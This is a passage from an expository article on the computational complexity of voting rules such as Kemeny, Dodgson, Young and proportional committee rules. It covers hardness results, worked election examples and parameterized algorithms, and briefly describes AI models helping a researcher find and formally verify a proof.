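Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result, also by translating MAX CUT and using groups of six. The translated elections are very large. For a network of ten points with four links each, Madarasi's construction has 461,320 alternatives, although a computer could solve the original puzzle by checking 512 splits. The theorem concerns how the work grows with the number of alternatives, so it doesn't show that a consensus ranking will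 be hard to compute when three people rank fifty job applicants.

### How Peters found the proof

Dwork and colleagues asked about three voters in 2001, and later papers called the question "wide open" and "famously open". Peters reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model running in a mode that divides work among many subagents, found the reduction in July 2026. He had been asking language models about five voters for some time, with little success. This time he supplied the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and told the model not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, which he considered a dead end. After about 6 hours and 45 minutes, it returned a proof for five voters that used groups of 26 alternatives instead of six.

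Peters then spent many rounds simplifying the proof with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Claude made little progress on the three-voter case but left notes and scripts. Given these and the five-voter proof, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a three-voter proof in about four hours. Peters says that he made his main mathematical contributions during the simplification that followed, and that he wrote the paper himself because current models explain their reasoning badly.

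He and the Claude models also proved the reduction correct in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check and Madarasi's separate proof make an error in the main result unlikely, even though both papers are recent preprints.

### The score and the winner

The three-voter theorem concerns the score, meaning the smallest total distance. Formally, the problem is to decide whether some ranking has a total of at most b, and it belongs to NP because the distances of a proposed ranking are easy to add up. Deciding whether a given alternative wins the election is a different problem, because the alternative must come first in a best ranking. Finding a ranking with that alternative on top doesn't prove that it wins, since another ranking might have a lower total.

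A computer could decide whether a given alternative is a Kemeny winner by sending one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. For every possible total t, the questions are whether some ranking achieves t or less, and whether some ranking with that alternative on top does. The alternative is a winner if the lowest achievable total is the same in both cases. Problems that can be solved with one such batch and a polynomial amount of further work form a class called parallel access to NP. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding the Kemeny winner is complete for this class, so it is as hard as any problem in it. Deciding the winner under Dodgson's or Young's rule is also complete for the class. According to *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2017), such a problem cannot be NP-complete unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which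 most researchers doubt.

Cases with few voters again took longer to settle. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (2016) proved completeness for parallel access to NP with four voters, and Lampis proved it with seven in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021). Peters thought that Lampis's ideas would probably also work for three voters, and Madarasi later proved the three-voter case. Completeness is now known for every fixed number of voters from three upwards.

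In practice, finding the winner is not much harder than finding the best score. A program that finds best rankings can decide whether Peter wins by running twice, once without restrictions and once with Peter fixed at the top. Madarasi shows that checking whether a proposed ranking is the best one is also hard with three voters, which matters more for public trust in the outcome. This problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems where a "no" has a short proof. A critic can quickly prove the officials wrong by presenting a better ranking, but officials with the right ranking may have no short proof that it is best.

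Combining the distances differently doesn't make the problem easier. One could minimise the largest distance to any ballot, so that no voter is too unhappy, or minimise the sum of the squared distances. Madarasi proves that both are NP-hard with three voters. His construction combines six copies of a hard election. If a ranking with the smallest total distance uses the same order in all six copies, it is equally far from the three ballots, so it also minimises the maximum and the sum of squares.

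### Other rules that start from majorities

Several other rules also take pairwise majorities as their input and remain hard for small electorates. The Banks set contains an alternative if it comes top in some group of alternatives that has no majority cycles and cannot be enlarged without creating one. Finding some member is easy. Start with any alternative, keep adding one that beats everything chosen so far, and stop when there are no more. The last one added is in the Banks set. Deciding whether a particular alternative belongs to it is NP-hard. The tournament equilibrium set is, roughly, a smallest group such that for each member, the best of the alternatives that beat it are also in the group. ("Best" here means chosen by the same rule, so the definition refers to itself on ever smaller sets.)

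| Rule | Smallest electorate with a hardness proof | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 3 voters | Peters; Madarasi |
| Slater | 3 voters | Madarasi |
| Banks set | 5 voters | Bachmeier and colleagues |
| Tournament equilibrium set | 7 voters | Bachmeier and colleagues |
| Ranked Pairs, with neutral treatment of ties | 8 voters (11 for odd numbers) | Bachmeier and colleagues |

Bachmeier and colleagues had proved that Slater's rule is hard to compute with seven voters. Madarasi's improvement follows almost immediately, because every margin in his elections is 1, and Kemeny's and Slater's rules agree whenever all margins are equal.

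These figures are upper limits on where hardness begins, and better constructions could lower the last three. But having few voters clearly doesn't make a rule easy to compute if it has to search among cycles. It doesn't make the cycles much simpler in practice either. Bachmeier and colleagues used a logic solver to find the smallest electorate that could produce the majorities in real and simulated elections, and eight voters were always enough. For more than eight million random tournaments on twelve alternatives, five were enough.

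River and Schulze avoid this search, so choosing Kemeny over them means paying for a ranking that minimises total disagreement.

### When the search gets easier

The problem becomes easy when, for every pair of alternatives, more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order. The majority preferences then cannot form a cycle. If majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, fewer than a third of the voters would disagree with each preference, so at least one voter would hold all three, which no ranking allows. Without cycles, the majority preferences form a single ranking, which a computer can find by sorting. Madarasi proves that if the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters, at least three, that allows that level of agreement.

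With four voters and no ties, every majority is at least 3 to 1, which is above two thirds, so the problem is easy. The problem is therefore hard for four voters only because of ties. Four is the only number of voters above two for which ruling out ties makes the problem easy.

Few real groups agree by two thirds on every pair, but Kemeny's rule can still be tractable if they disagree on only a few. Betzler and colleagues proved in 2009 that it is fixed-parameter tractable in the average distance between two ballots. To see why, suppose a pair is contested if fewer than three quarters of the voters agree on its order, and an alternative x appears in no contested pair. If a beats x and x beats b, at least three quarters of the voters prefer a to x, and at least three quarters prefer x to b. At least half must hold both preferences and therefore prefer a to b. No majority then opposes ranking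 everything that beats x above it and everything x beats below it, so the computer can fix x in place and solve the two groups separately.

The search now only has to cover the alternatives in contested pairs. Two randomly chosen voters disagree about a contested pair with probability greater than 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8, so if the average distance between ballots is d, there are fewer than 8d/3 contested pairs. If d is 6, there are at most 15 contested pairs, containing at most 30 alternatives. The subset method then takes about 16 minutes, even if the ballots rank a thousand alternatives.

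The limitation is that d must be small in absolute terms. Two random rankings of a thousand alternatives differ on about 250,000 pairs, and people who rank a thousand things honestly will differ on far more than six. In the hard three-voter elections, two ballots disagree on average on two thirds of all pairs of alternatives, the maximum possible for three ballots.

Adding voters can also make the problem easier. In a model by Colin Mallows, there is a true ranking and each voter reports a noisy copy of it. The probability of a ballot at distance d from the truth is proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1. Kemeny's rule then selects the most likely true ranking, which is one argument for using it. Madarasi's result implies that finding this ranking is NP-hard in the worst case with three voters, but in this model a large electorate usually has no majority cycles. With φ = 0.8, two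 alternatives that are neighbours in the true ranking appear in the right order on 1/(1 + φ), or about 56%, of the ballots, and pairs further apart do better. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that with fifty alternatives and about 1,640 voters, every pairwise majority matches the true ranking with a probability of at least 95%. When that happens, sorting the alternatives by majority preference gives the Kemeny ranking and replaces a search that might have taken 89 years.

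This works only if voters are making mistakes about a common truth. If they want different things, adding voters may leave the same cycle in place. Copying each of Peters's three ballots a million times gives an election with three million voters and the same best rankings.

Another common exact method is to write the problem as an integer program. Each pair of alternatives gets a yes-or-no variable that records which comes first, and every three alternatives get two constraints that forbid cycles. Fifty alternatives need 1,225 variables and 39,200 constraints, which is far less to store than the 10^15 sets of the subset method. The solver first allows fractional values, which gives a lower limit on any ranking's total disagreement with the voters. If it finds a ranking that meets this limit, that ranking is best and the solver can stop. Otherwise it fixes some of the variables and tries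 again, and in the worst case the number of attempts grows exponentially.

One can also settle for a ranking that is nearly best. The simplest approach is to choose the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others. By the triangle inequality, its total is at most 2 − 2/n times the lowest possible for n voters, which is 4/3 for three voters and less than 2 for any electorate. In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave an approximation scheme that, for any fixed percentage of error, finds a ranking within that percentage of the lowest total in polynomial time. Because distances are whole numbers, a small enough error would mean solving the problem exactly, so the running time can't stay reasonable as the error shrinks to zero.

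A nearly best ranking works well as a consensus list, such as a combined set of search results, but is less reliable for choosing a single winner. Suppose three voters rank fifty alternatives and split 2 to 1 on all 1,225 pairs, so every ranking has a total distance of at least 1,225. Moving the thirteenth alternative in the best ranking to the top reverses its order with twelve others and adds at most 12 to the total, which is less than 1%. A ranking within 1% of the best could therefore put any of the best ranking's top thirteen alternatives first.

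## Finding the smallest change that produces a winner: Dodgson's and Young's rules

Computing Kemeny's rule requires a search for one ranking of all the alternatives. Dodgson's and Young's rules instead score each alternative separately by how far it is from being a Condorcet winner, and the closest one wins. If a Condorcet winner exists, both rules elect it.

### Swapping neighbours and deleting ballots

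Charles Dodgson proposed his rule in a pamphlet in 1876. An alternative's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours on a ballot that would make it the Condorcet winner. The thirteen voters with the majority cycle cast these ballots:

- four rank Peter, Paul, James
- four rank James, Peter, Paul
- three rank Paul, James, Peter
- two rank Paul, Peter, James

Winning a pairwise contest takes 7 votes. Peter beats Paul but has only 6 votes against James. Swapping James and Peter on one of the ballots that read Paul, James, Peter gives Peter a seventh vote, so his score is 1. Paul has 5 votes against Peter and needs two swaps, and James has 4 votes against Paul and needs three. Peter wins because he needs the fewest swaps.

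In this election, every swap can gain a vote that the alternative needs. Larger elections are less convenient. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, give an example with a hundred voters in five groups of twenty:

- group 1: d, c, b, a
- group 2: a, d, c, b
- group 3: b, a, d, c
- group 4: c, d, a, b
- group 5: c, b, a, d

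Alternative a beats d by 60 to 40 but loses to both b and c by the same margin, so it needs 11 more votes against each of them. No ballot has c directly above a, so a has to pass another alternative before it can pass c. On group 4's ballots, that alternative is d, which a already beats, so the extra swap wouldn't help. The solution with the fewest swaps is to raise a two places, past b and then c, on eleven ballots from group 1 or group 5, for a score of 22. A computer that starts with the wrong ballots may have to backtrack, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially.

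H. Peyton Young proposed his rule in 1977. An alternative's Young score is the smallest number of ballots that officials would have to delete so that it wins or ties every pairwise contest. (A stricter version, which some researchers also call Young's rule, requires it to win every contest.) Caragiannis and colleagues illustrate the rule with six ballots:

- ballots 1 and 2: a, b, c, d
- ballot 3: a, b, d, c
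- ballot 4: c, a, d, b
- ballot 5: d, b, a, c
- ballot 6: d, b, c, a

| | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against c | Votes against d | Young score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **b** | 2 | – | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **c** | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| **d** | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |

Alternative a is already the Condorcet winner, so it wins with a score of 0. Alternative b loses to a by 4 to 2, and each deletion can reduce that gap by only one vote, so b needs at least two deletions. Deleting ballots 1 and 2 makes b tie with a, but both ballots also favoured b over d, so b then loses to d by 3 to 1. Deleting ballots 1 and 4 works, because b then ties with both a and d and beats c.

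Alternative d also needs two deletions, and removing ballots 1 and 2 works. Alternative c loses to b by 5 to 1, so it needs at least four. Four are enough because ballot 4 ranks c first, so c at least ties every other alternative when only ballot 4 and one other remain.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Deleting a ballot can help an alternative against one rival and hurt it against another. A few swaps on the right ballot can help it against several rivals at once. Both scores therefore depend on finding a good combination of ballots.

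*Determining the Winner of a Dodgson Election is Hard* (Fellows, Jansen and colleagues, 2009) makes this explicit by translating set cover, a well-known NP-hard problem, into Dodgson scores. The problem is to decide whether k sets from a given collection together contain every item. For example, if the collection is {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, two sets are enough, because {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} contain all six items.

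In the translation, each item becomes an alternative and each set becomes a ballot. Each set's ballot ranks a strong rival y first, then filler alternatives, then the items in the set, then the alternative x, with enough fillers to put six alternatives between y and x. Overtaking y on such a ballot therefore takes seven swaps. Further ballots ensure that x needs one more vote against every item and two more against y, and that gaining votes on those further ballots takes too many swaps to help. With a limit of 14 swaps, x has to overtake y on exactly two of the sets' ballots, passing the items in those two sets on the way. It becomes the Condorcet winner only if the two sets cover every item.

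Set cover is hard only when there are many items and many sets, because a few items can form only a few different sets and a few sets can form only a few combinations. The elections in this translation therefore have many alternatives and many voters, so they don't show whether the voting problem is hard when either number is small.

Deciding who wins under Dodgson's or Young's rule is, like deciding the Kemeny winner, complete for parallel access to NP. Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe proved this for Dodgson's rule in 1997. The single batch of questions to the NP solver covers every alternative and every possible Dodgson score. With m alternatives and n voters, raising an alternative to the top of every ballot takes at most n(m − 1) swaps and always makes it the Condorcet winner. So m × n(m − 1) questions are enough, or 9,000 for ten alternatives and a hundred voters.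 According to Caragiannis and colleagues, deciding the Dodgson winner was the first problem complete for this class that arose naturally in the real world. Earlier examples were artificial or purely mathematical.

### Few alternatives

Two voters who submit the same ranking are interchangeable, so a computer can group identical ballots and store only the number in each group. With m alternatives there are at most m! types of ballot. The thirteen voters use four of the six possible types.

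To find Paul's Young score, let p, q, r and s be the number of ballots to delete from the four groups, in the order listed earlier. The groups contain 4, 4, 3 and 2 ballots. Paul must at least tie with Peter and at least tie with James, so the task is to minimise p + q + r + s subject to

(3 − r) + (2 − s) ≥ (4 − p) + (4 − q)

(4 − p) + (3 − r) + (2 − s) ≥ 4 − q

where each variable is a whole number between 0 and the size of its group. The smallest possible total is 3, for example with q = 3 and the others at zero.

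The number of variables in this integer program depends on the number of ballot types. If 13 million people voted in the same proportions, the constants would change from 4 to 4 million and from 3 to 3 million, but the program would still have four variables and two constraints. Dodgson's rule leads to a similar program, whose variables record the number of ballots of each type on which the alternative moves up one place, two places and so on. There are fewer than m × m! of these variables.

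Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that, for any fixed number of variables, a computer can solve an integer program in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write it down. The number of digits grows very slowly with the electorate. In binary, a count of up to a thousand takes 10 digits, a count of up to a million takes 20, and a count of up to 100 million takes 27. Homan and Hemaspaandra estimate that the time for Dodgson scores grows at least with the square of the number of digits. If the square is right, going from a thousand voters to a million multiplies the work by about four. (Someone still has to read every ballot once to get the counts.)

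Without Lenstra's theorem, the obvious method is to try every possible value of every variable. With five alternatives and up to a thousand ballots of each type, that means about 10^360 combinations for Young's rule. The exponent grows with the number of types, so this method takes polynomial time only when m is fixed. Lenstra's theorem makes both rules fixed-parameter tractable in m, and they pass the voter test.

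This does not guarantee that the computation will be fast.

| Alternatives | Types of ballot (m!) | Sets of rivals that a ballot can place above a given alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 |

Even if the time only doubled with each additional variable, a program with 120 variables would take about 10^36 steps, or 4 × 10^19 years at a billion steps a second. Lenstra's worst-case bound is even higher. In practice, solvers often handle programs with hundreds of variables in seconds, because they rarely meet the worst case. But with ten alternatives, the program could have millions of variables, and almost all of a town's ballots might be of different types, so grouping them would save very little.

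Young's rule allows a coarser grouping, shown in the last column. The effect of deleting a ballot depends only on which rivals are above Paul, not on their order. There are 2^(m − 1) possible sets of rivals, so ten alternatives need at most 512 variables for each score. Under Dodgson's rule the order of the rivals above Paul does matter, because he has to overtake them one at a time. Only the order below him can be ignored, which leaves 986,410 types for ten alternatives.

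Officials cannot always simplify the counts further by converting them to percentages, because copying every ballot can change the Dodgson winner. Suppose a ties with three rivals and beats everyone else, and each tie takes one swap to break, so its score is 3. Alternative b loses only to a, by two votes, and can overtake it with two swaps. If the others have higher scores, b wins. If each ballot is replaced with ten copies, a still needs 3 swaps to break its ties, but b trails by 20 votes and needs 11, so a wins. The argument for replacing a full count with a sample relied on the assumption that only proportions matter, so it doesn't carry over directly to Dodgson's rule.

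### Few voters

Young's rule is easy to compute when there are few voters, even if there are many alternatives. With n voters, there are 2^n ways to choose which ballots to keep, and checking each one only requires counting votes. For twenty voters, that is about a million ways, whether they rank ten alternatives or ten thousand. The rule is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in n as well as in m. Like the second imaginary rule in the introduction, it is hard only when n and m are both large.

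Dodgson's rule is more complicated, but a computer only has to consider moving x up, because moving x down a ballot or swapping two of its rivals never helps x become the Condorcet winner. Each ballot has at most m positions for x, so n ballots give at most m^n combinations. With three voters and a thousand alternatives, there are up to a billion combinations for each alternative. The computation is polynomial for any fixed number of voters, whereas Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with three voters.

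But the exponent grows with the number of voters. A hiring committee with five members and 300 applicants has about 2.4 × 10^12 combinations to check for each applicant. At a billion combinations a second, that takes 40 minutes per applicant and more than eight days for all of them. If the committee had seven members, checking a single applicant would take seven years.

Fellows and colleagues prove that computing the Dodgson score is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, n, so a method that keeps n out of the exponent of m is unlikely to exist. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network whose points have k colours contains k points, one of each colour, that are all linked to each other. This problem is W[1]-hard in k.

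Their translation has two ballots for each colour. Both place the same row of alternatives above x, one in ascending and the other in descending order, and x has to overtake each alternative once. There are no spare swaps, so x overtakes some of the alternatives on one ballot and the rest on the other. The place where this divides the row represents the chosen point.

Each pair of colours also has two ballots that work the same way, except that the meeting place represents a chosen link. On these ballots, x overtakes the alternatives for every other link between the two colours, but not the four for the chosen link. It can overtake those four only on the ballots for the two individual colours, and only if the chosen link connects the two chosen points.

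For k colours, the election has 2k(k + 1) voters, including those whose ballots set up the initial vote totals. That is 24 voters for three colours and 220 for ten, however many points the network has. A larger network only makes the ballots longer, so a fast method for elections with few voters would also solve the puzzle for large networks.

The committee may still get a quick answer if some applicant is close to winning. Betzler, Guo and Niedermeier found a method that decides whether an alternative's Dodgson score is at most t in about 2^t × nt + nm steps. It goes through the ballots one at a time and records the fewest swaps needed so far for each combination of votes gained. For five voters, 300 applicants and a limit of 20 swaps, that is about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second. Young's rule has no comparable shortcut. Deciding whether t deletions are enough is complete for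 W[2], a class researchers believe is at least as hard as W[1]. A computer can try every set of t ballots, but the number of steps then grows with the number of voters raised to the power t.

### Approximate scores

For Dodgson's rule, a fast method can also estimate the scores with an error bound that depends only on the number of alternatives, m. The method repeatedly moves x up on whichever ballot gains x the most needed votes per place moved. Caragiannis and colleagues report that the estimate is never below the true score and never more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1) times as high. This factor is about 2.8 for ten alternatives and 7.5 for a thousand. It grows like the logarithm of m, and under standard assumptions no efficient method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly.

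Electing the alternative with the lowest estimate is riskier. If three alternatives have true scores of 10, 11 and 12, a method that is accurate to within a factor of 2 could estimate them at 18, 16 and 14, which reverses the order. A separate theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always distinguish a Dodgson winner from an alternative in roughly the last 6√m places, where m is the number of alternatives. With 10,000 alternatives, that means the last 600. For the strict version of Young's rule, no efficient method can estimate even the scores to within any guaranteed factor unless P = NP.

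### Large electorates

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Homan and Hemaspaandra show that Dodgson's rule is usually easy when voters far outnumber alternatives and every ranking is equally likely on each ballot. Their method computes x's score as follows:

1. For each rival that x does not already beat, count how many more votes x needs.
2. Count the ballots on which that rival is directly above x.
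3. If there are enough such ballots for every rival, add up the votes needed. The total is the Dodgson score, and the answer is "definitely".
4. Otherwise, make a guess and answer "maybe".

A "definitely" answer is always correct. One swap gains x one vote against one rival, so x needs at least as many swaps as the total number of votes it must gain. If every rival is directly above x on enough ballots, that many swaps is enough. The method gives a definite answer for Peter, Paul and James. In the election with a hundred voters, it returns "maybe" for a, because c is never directly above a.

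With 10,000 random ballots and ten alternatives, a given rival is directly above x on about 1,000 ballots, and x is typically only about 50 votes short of half, so the method has plenty of ballots to work with. With a hundred alternatives, the rival is directly above x on only about 100 ballots, and among the 9,900 ordered pairs of alternatives, some shortfalls will probably be more than 100 votes.

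The probability that the method answers "maybe" for at least one alternative is less than

2(m² − m)e^(−n/(8m²)).

| Alternatives | Voters that guarantee definite answers in 95% of random elections |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,340 |
| 10 | 6,550 |
| 100 | 1.03 million |
| 1,000 | 140 million |

Success becomes more likely with more voters and less likely with more alternatives. (Both the original paper and the theorem in the chapter by Caragiannis and colleagues require voters to far outnumber alternatives. One passage in the chapter's introduction reverses this by mistake.) With ten voters and a thousand alternatives, the formula gives a bound of about two million, which is useless because no probability exceeds one.

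The computation is also fast, taking about n × m² steps for an election with n voters and m alternatives. With 100 million voters and ten alternatives, it takes about 10 seconds at a billion steps a second.

Real voters do not rank alternatives at random. If 70% of them prefer a popular rival to x, x's shortfall against that rival is a fifth of the electorate, and there may not be enough ballots with the rival directly above x. This shortage matters less if x has no chance of winning. The sum of x's shortfalls is a lower limit on its score, so a computer can rule x out without knowing its exact score if another alternative's known score is below that limit.

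Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, study elections using semi-random analysis. An adversary who wants the computation to be hard chooses a probability distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and the voter's ballot is then drawn at random from that distribution.

In one model, each voter submits the adversary's ranking with probability 1/m and a random ranking otherwise. Dodgson's rule is still easy to compute if the number of voters grows at least as fast as m² log² m. With ten alternatives, the adversary can raise a rival's expected share against x to at most 55%, which leaves x short by about 5% of the ballots. The rival is directly above x on at least 9% of the ballots on average, so there are enough ballots where a single swap puts x above the rival. With about 42,400 voters, the proved bound gives a 95% chance of a definite score for any one alternative.

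Kemeny's rule stays hard under the same noise unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that a randomised method can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Few researchers believe the two are equal. In a very large electorate the random ballots nearly cancel out, so the adversary's pattern of majorities remains visible in the margins. The proof needs on the order of m^15 voters for m alternatives, or about 10^15 voters for ten alternatives. It shows that no efficient method works for every size of election, but it has little bearing on real elections with ten alternatives.

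The type of noise matters too. Xia and Zheng also consider voters who are sure about their top choices and nearly indifferent about the rest, as people often are when a recommender system offers them thousands of items. For example, the top 100 places on a ballot might be fixed while the other 9,900 are in random order. Dodgson's and Young's rules remain hard to compute in this model unless NP equals ZPP. The adversary puts a hard election in the top places and fills the lower places with irrelevant alternatives. Alternatives at the bottom of every ballot don't change the scores of those above, so shuffling them doesn't make the hard part easier.

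For Young's rule with completely random ballots, the score is conjectured, without proof, to be usually easy to compute. Both rules are easy to compute for any number of voters and alternatives when preferences are single-peaked. This means that the alternatives lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction.

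### Five rules under both tests

With few alternatives, the subset method for Kemeny's rule works for Slater's rule if every majority counts as 1. A computer can also try all m! rankings for Ranked Pairs with neutral treatment of ties because, as Bachmeier and colleagues note, it is easy to check whether the procedure could produce a given ranking. All five rules pass the voter test, but they differ widely on the alternative test.

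| Rule | Few alternatives, many voters | Few voters, many alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Fixed-parameter tractable | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Slater | Fixed-parameter tractable | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Ranked Pairs, with neutral treatment of ties | Fixed-parameter tractable | NP-hard with 8 voters and with 10 or more; unknown for 3 to 7 and for 9 (not covered by the proofs of Bachmeier and colleagues) |
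| Dodgson | Fixed-parameter tractable | Polynomial for each fixed number of voters, but computing the score is W[1]-hard |
| Young | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |

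## Hardness from weights, committees and coalitions

All five of these rules pass the voter test, but they give every voter one vote and fill a single seat. A large number of voters can be part of what makes collective choice hard when votes are unequal, when an election fills several seats, or when a fairness condition applies to every group of voters.

### Unequal weights

Shareholders have one vote per share, and a party that votes as a block in parliament has one vote per seat. Such weights make finding the winner hardly any harder, because a computer adds 5 to a total instead of 1. Planning how to vote can be much harder. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, studied a coalition of weighted voters that knows everyone else's ballots and wants a particular alternative to win. Under several common rules, deciding whether the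 coalition can succeed is NP-hard with only three or four alternatives.

Their proof for Copeland's rule starts from the partition problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. Take the list 5, 4, 3, 2, whose total is 14. Each number becomes a coalition member with that many votes. The other voters cast 48 ballots:

- 16 rank p, a, b, c
- 16 rank c, p, b, a
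- 8 rank a, b, c, p
- 8 rank b, a, c, p

On these ballots p beats a and b, both of those beat c, and c beats p, each by 32 to 16. The coalition's 14 votes cannot overturn a margin of 16, so they can affect only the contest between a and b, which is tied at 24 to 24. p has two wins and nobody else has more than one, but the winner of a contest between a and b would also have two and would tie with p. For p to win outright, the coalition has to preserve the tie between a and b by putting exactly 7 votes on each side. It can do this if the members with 5 and 2 votes rank a above b and the members with 4 and 3 votes rank b above a. A coalition with weights 5, 5 and 4 also has 14 votes, but it fails because no combination of its weights adds up to 7.

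The same construction works for a list of any length and always uses four alternatives. Sixty members can take sides in about 10^18 ways, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 37 years.

The number of alternatives at which the problem becomes hard depends on the rule. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) found this number for Ranked Pairs in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) showed that under the Schulze method the problem does not become hard at any number of alternatives.

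| Rule | Fewest alternatives at which the weighted coalition's problem is NP-hard |
|---|---|
| Borda, veto, single transferable vote | 3 |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 |
| Ranked Pairs, with a fixed order for breaking ties | 5 |
| Plurality, Schulze | None (polynomial for any number) |

Plurality is easy because every member should vote for p. The Schulze method is easy for a similar reason. If the coalition can make p one of the winners, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot, so nobody has to work out how to divide the weights.

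### The number of voters or the variety of weights?

If the 14 votes in the example belonged to 14 people with one vote each, the coalition could split 7 to 7 without any search. More generally, when weights are equal, it only matters how many members cast each possible ballot. With three alternatives there are six possible ballots, and a coalition of 40 has about 1.2 million ways to divide itself among them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of alternatives, the number of such divisions is polynomial in the size of the coalition. (With equal weights, the number of alternatives becomes the obstacle again. Under Borda, the problem is NP-hard for a coalition of just two when the number of alternatives can grow, according to a result reported in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020).)

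Listing identical ballots once with a count has a different effect from giving one voter that many votes. Five people with the same opinion can split 3 to 2, but a shareholder with five votes must cast them all the same way. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* found no natural election problem that stops being solvable in polynomial time when the input lists ballots with counts, whereas weights usually make problems harder.

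A large coalition isn't enough to make the problem hard either. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that, for Ranked Pairs, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter combines the number of alternatives with the number of different weights in the coalition. The integer program has the same number of variables for a coalition of a million as for a coalition of ten if both have the same three weights.

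The weights also have to be large for the problem to be hard. In the Copeland example, a computer can go through the members one at a time and keep a list of every total that some of them could reach. Sixty members with up to 1,000 votes each can reach at most 60,000 different totals, so this takes about 3.6 million steps. With ten billion shares between them, it would take 600 billion steps, or ten minutes at a billion steps per second. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* uses the same kind of list to choose which voters to bribe under plurality when each has a weight and a price. That problem is NP-complete in general, but polynomial if either the weights or the prices are small.

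This task is a counterexample to the claim that voters contribute almost nothing to hardness, because the number of alternatives stays at four while the coalition grows. But the hardness requires many voters with many different and very large weights, and few real institutions have weights large enough to make the list of totals too long to compute in practice.

Honest officials can face the same problem as the coalition. If they have counted some of the weighted ballots and want to know whether p could still win, they must determine whether the remaining voters could cast ballots that elect p. Determining whether the current leader could still lose is often easier. Under Borda, Copeland, maximin and veto, it is enough to check, for each rival, whether the leader would lose if every remaining ballot put that rival first and the leader last. Conitzer and colleagues prove that even this question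 is NP-complete under single transferable vote with three alternatives.

### Electing a committee

Many elections fill several places at once, such as seats on a council or places on a shortlist of proposals. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose a committee of 10 from 100 alternatives. A computer that scored a billion committees a second would score them all in about five hours, but it would take about 17,000 years if the committee had 20 members.

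Some rules avoid the search by scoring each alternative separately and taking the top ten. This can leave a large minority with none of the alternatives it supports, because the same majority may fill every place. Rules designed to represent more voters have to score the committee as a whole. In the versions below, each voter lists the alternatives they approve of.

- **Chamberlin-Courant** elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve.
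- **Proportional approval voting** gives a committee 1 point for a voter's first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The committee with the most points wins.
- **Minimax approval voting** measures the distance between a ballot and a committee by counting the alternatives that appear in only one of them. It elects the committee whose distance to the worst-off voter is smallest.

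Suppose 100 voters fill two places. Seventy approve a and b, 29 approve c and d, and one approves e, f and g.

| Committee | Voters with an approved member | Proportional approval score | Largest distance to a ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 70 | 105 | 5 |
| a, c | 99 | 99 | 5 |
| a, e | 71 | 71 | 4 |
| e, f | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

Chamberlin-Courant elects a and c (or an equivalent pair, such as b and d). Proportional approval voting elects a and b, because a second member for the 70 voters adds 35 points, while a first member for the 29 voters adds 29. Under minimax, a and e tie with e and f, even though 99 of the 100 voters approve of neither e nor f. The single voter has such influence because a longer ballot is further from any committee that includes none of its candidates.

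All three rules are NP-hard to compute, even if no voter approves more than two alternatives and no alternative has more than three approvals. The proof for Chamberlin-Courant turns a network into an election. Each point becomes an alternative, and each link becomes a voter who approves the points at its two ends. A committee that represents every voter is then a set of points that touches every link, and finding a small such set is a well-known NP-hard problem. Every link adds a voter, so these elections have many voters as well as many alternatives.

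Yang and Wang (2023), in *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination*, collected and extended the results for each parameter.

| Rule | Few alternatives | Few voters | Small committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin-Courant | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable | W[2]-hard |
| Proportional approval voting | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable | W[1]-hard |
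| Minimax approval voting | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable | W[2]-hard |

With few alternatives, a computer can try every committee. There are only 184,756 ways to choose a committee of ten from twenty alternatives, and scoring each committee takes a single pass through the ballots.

With few voters, most alternatives are interchangeable. Three voters divide the alternatives into at most eight types, according to which of the three approve them, so the computer only has to decide how many members of each type to elect. Chamberlin-Courant can also be solved by a simple method similar to the subset method for Kemeny's rule. It goes through the alternatives one at a time and records, for every set of voters, the smallest committee that represents all of them. This takes about 2^n × m steps, or ten seconds for 20 voters and 10,000 alternatives.

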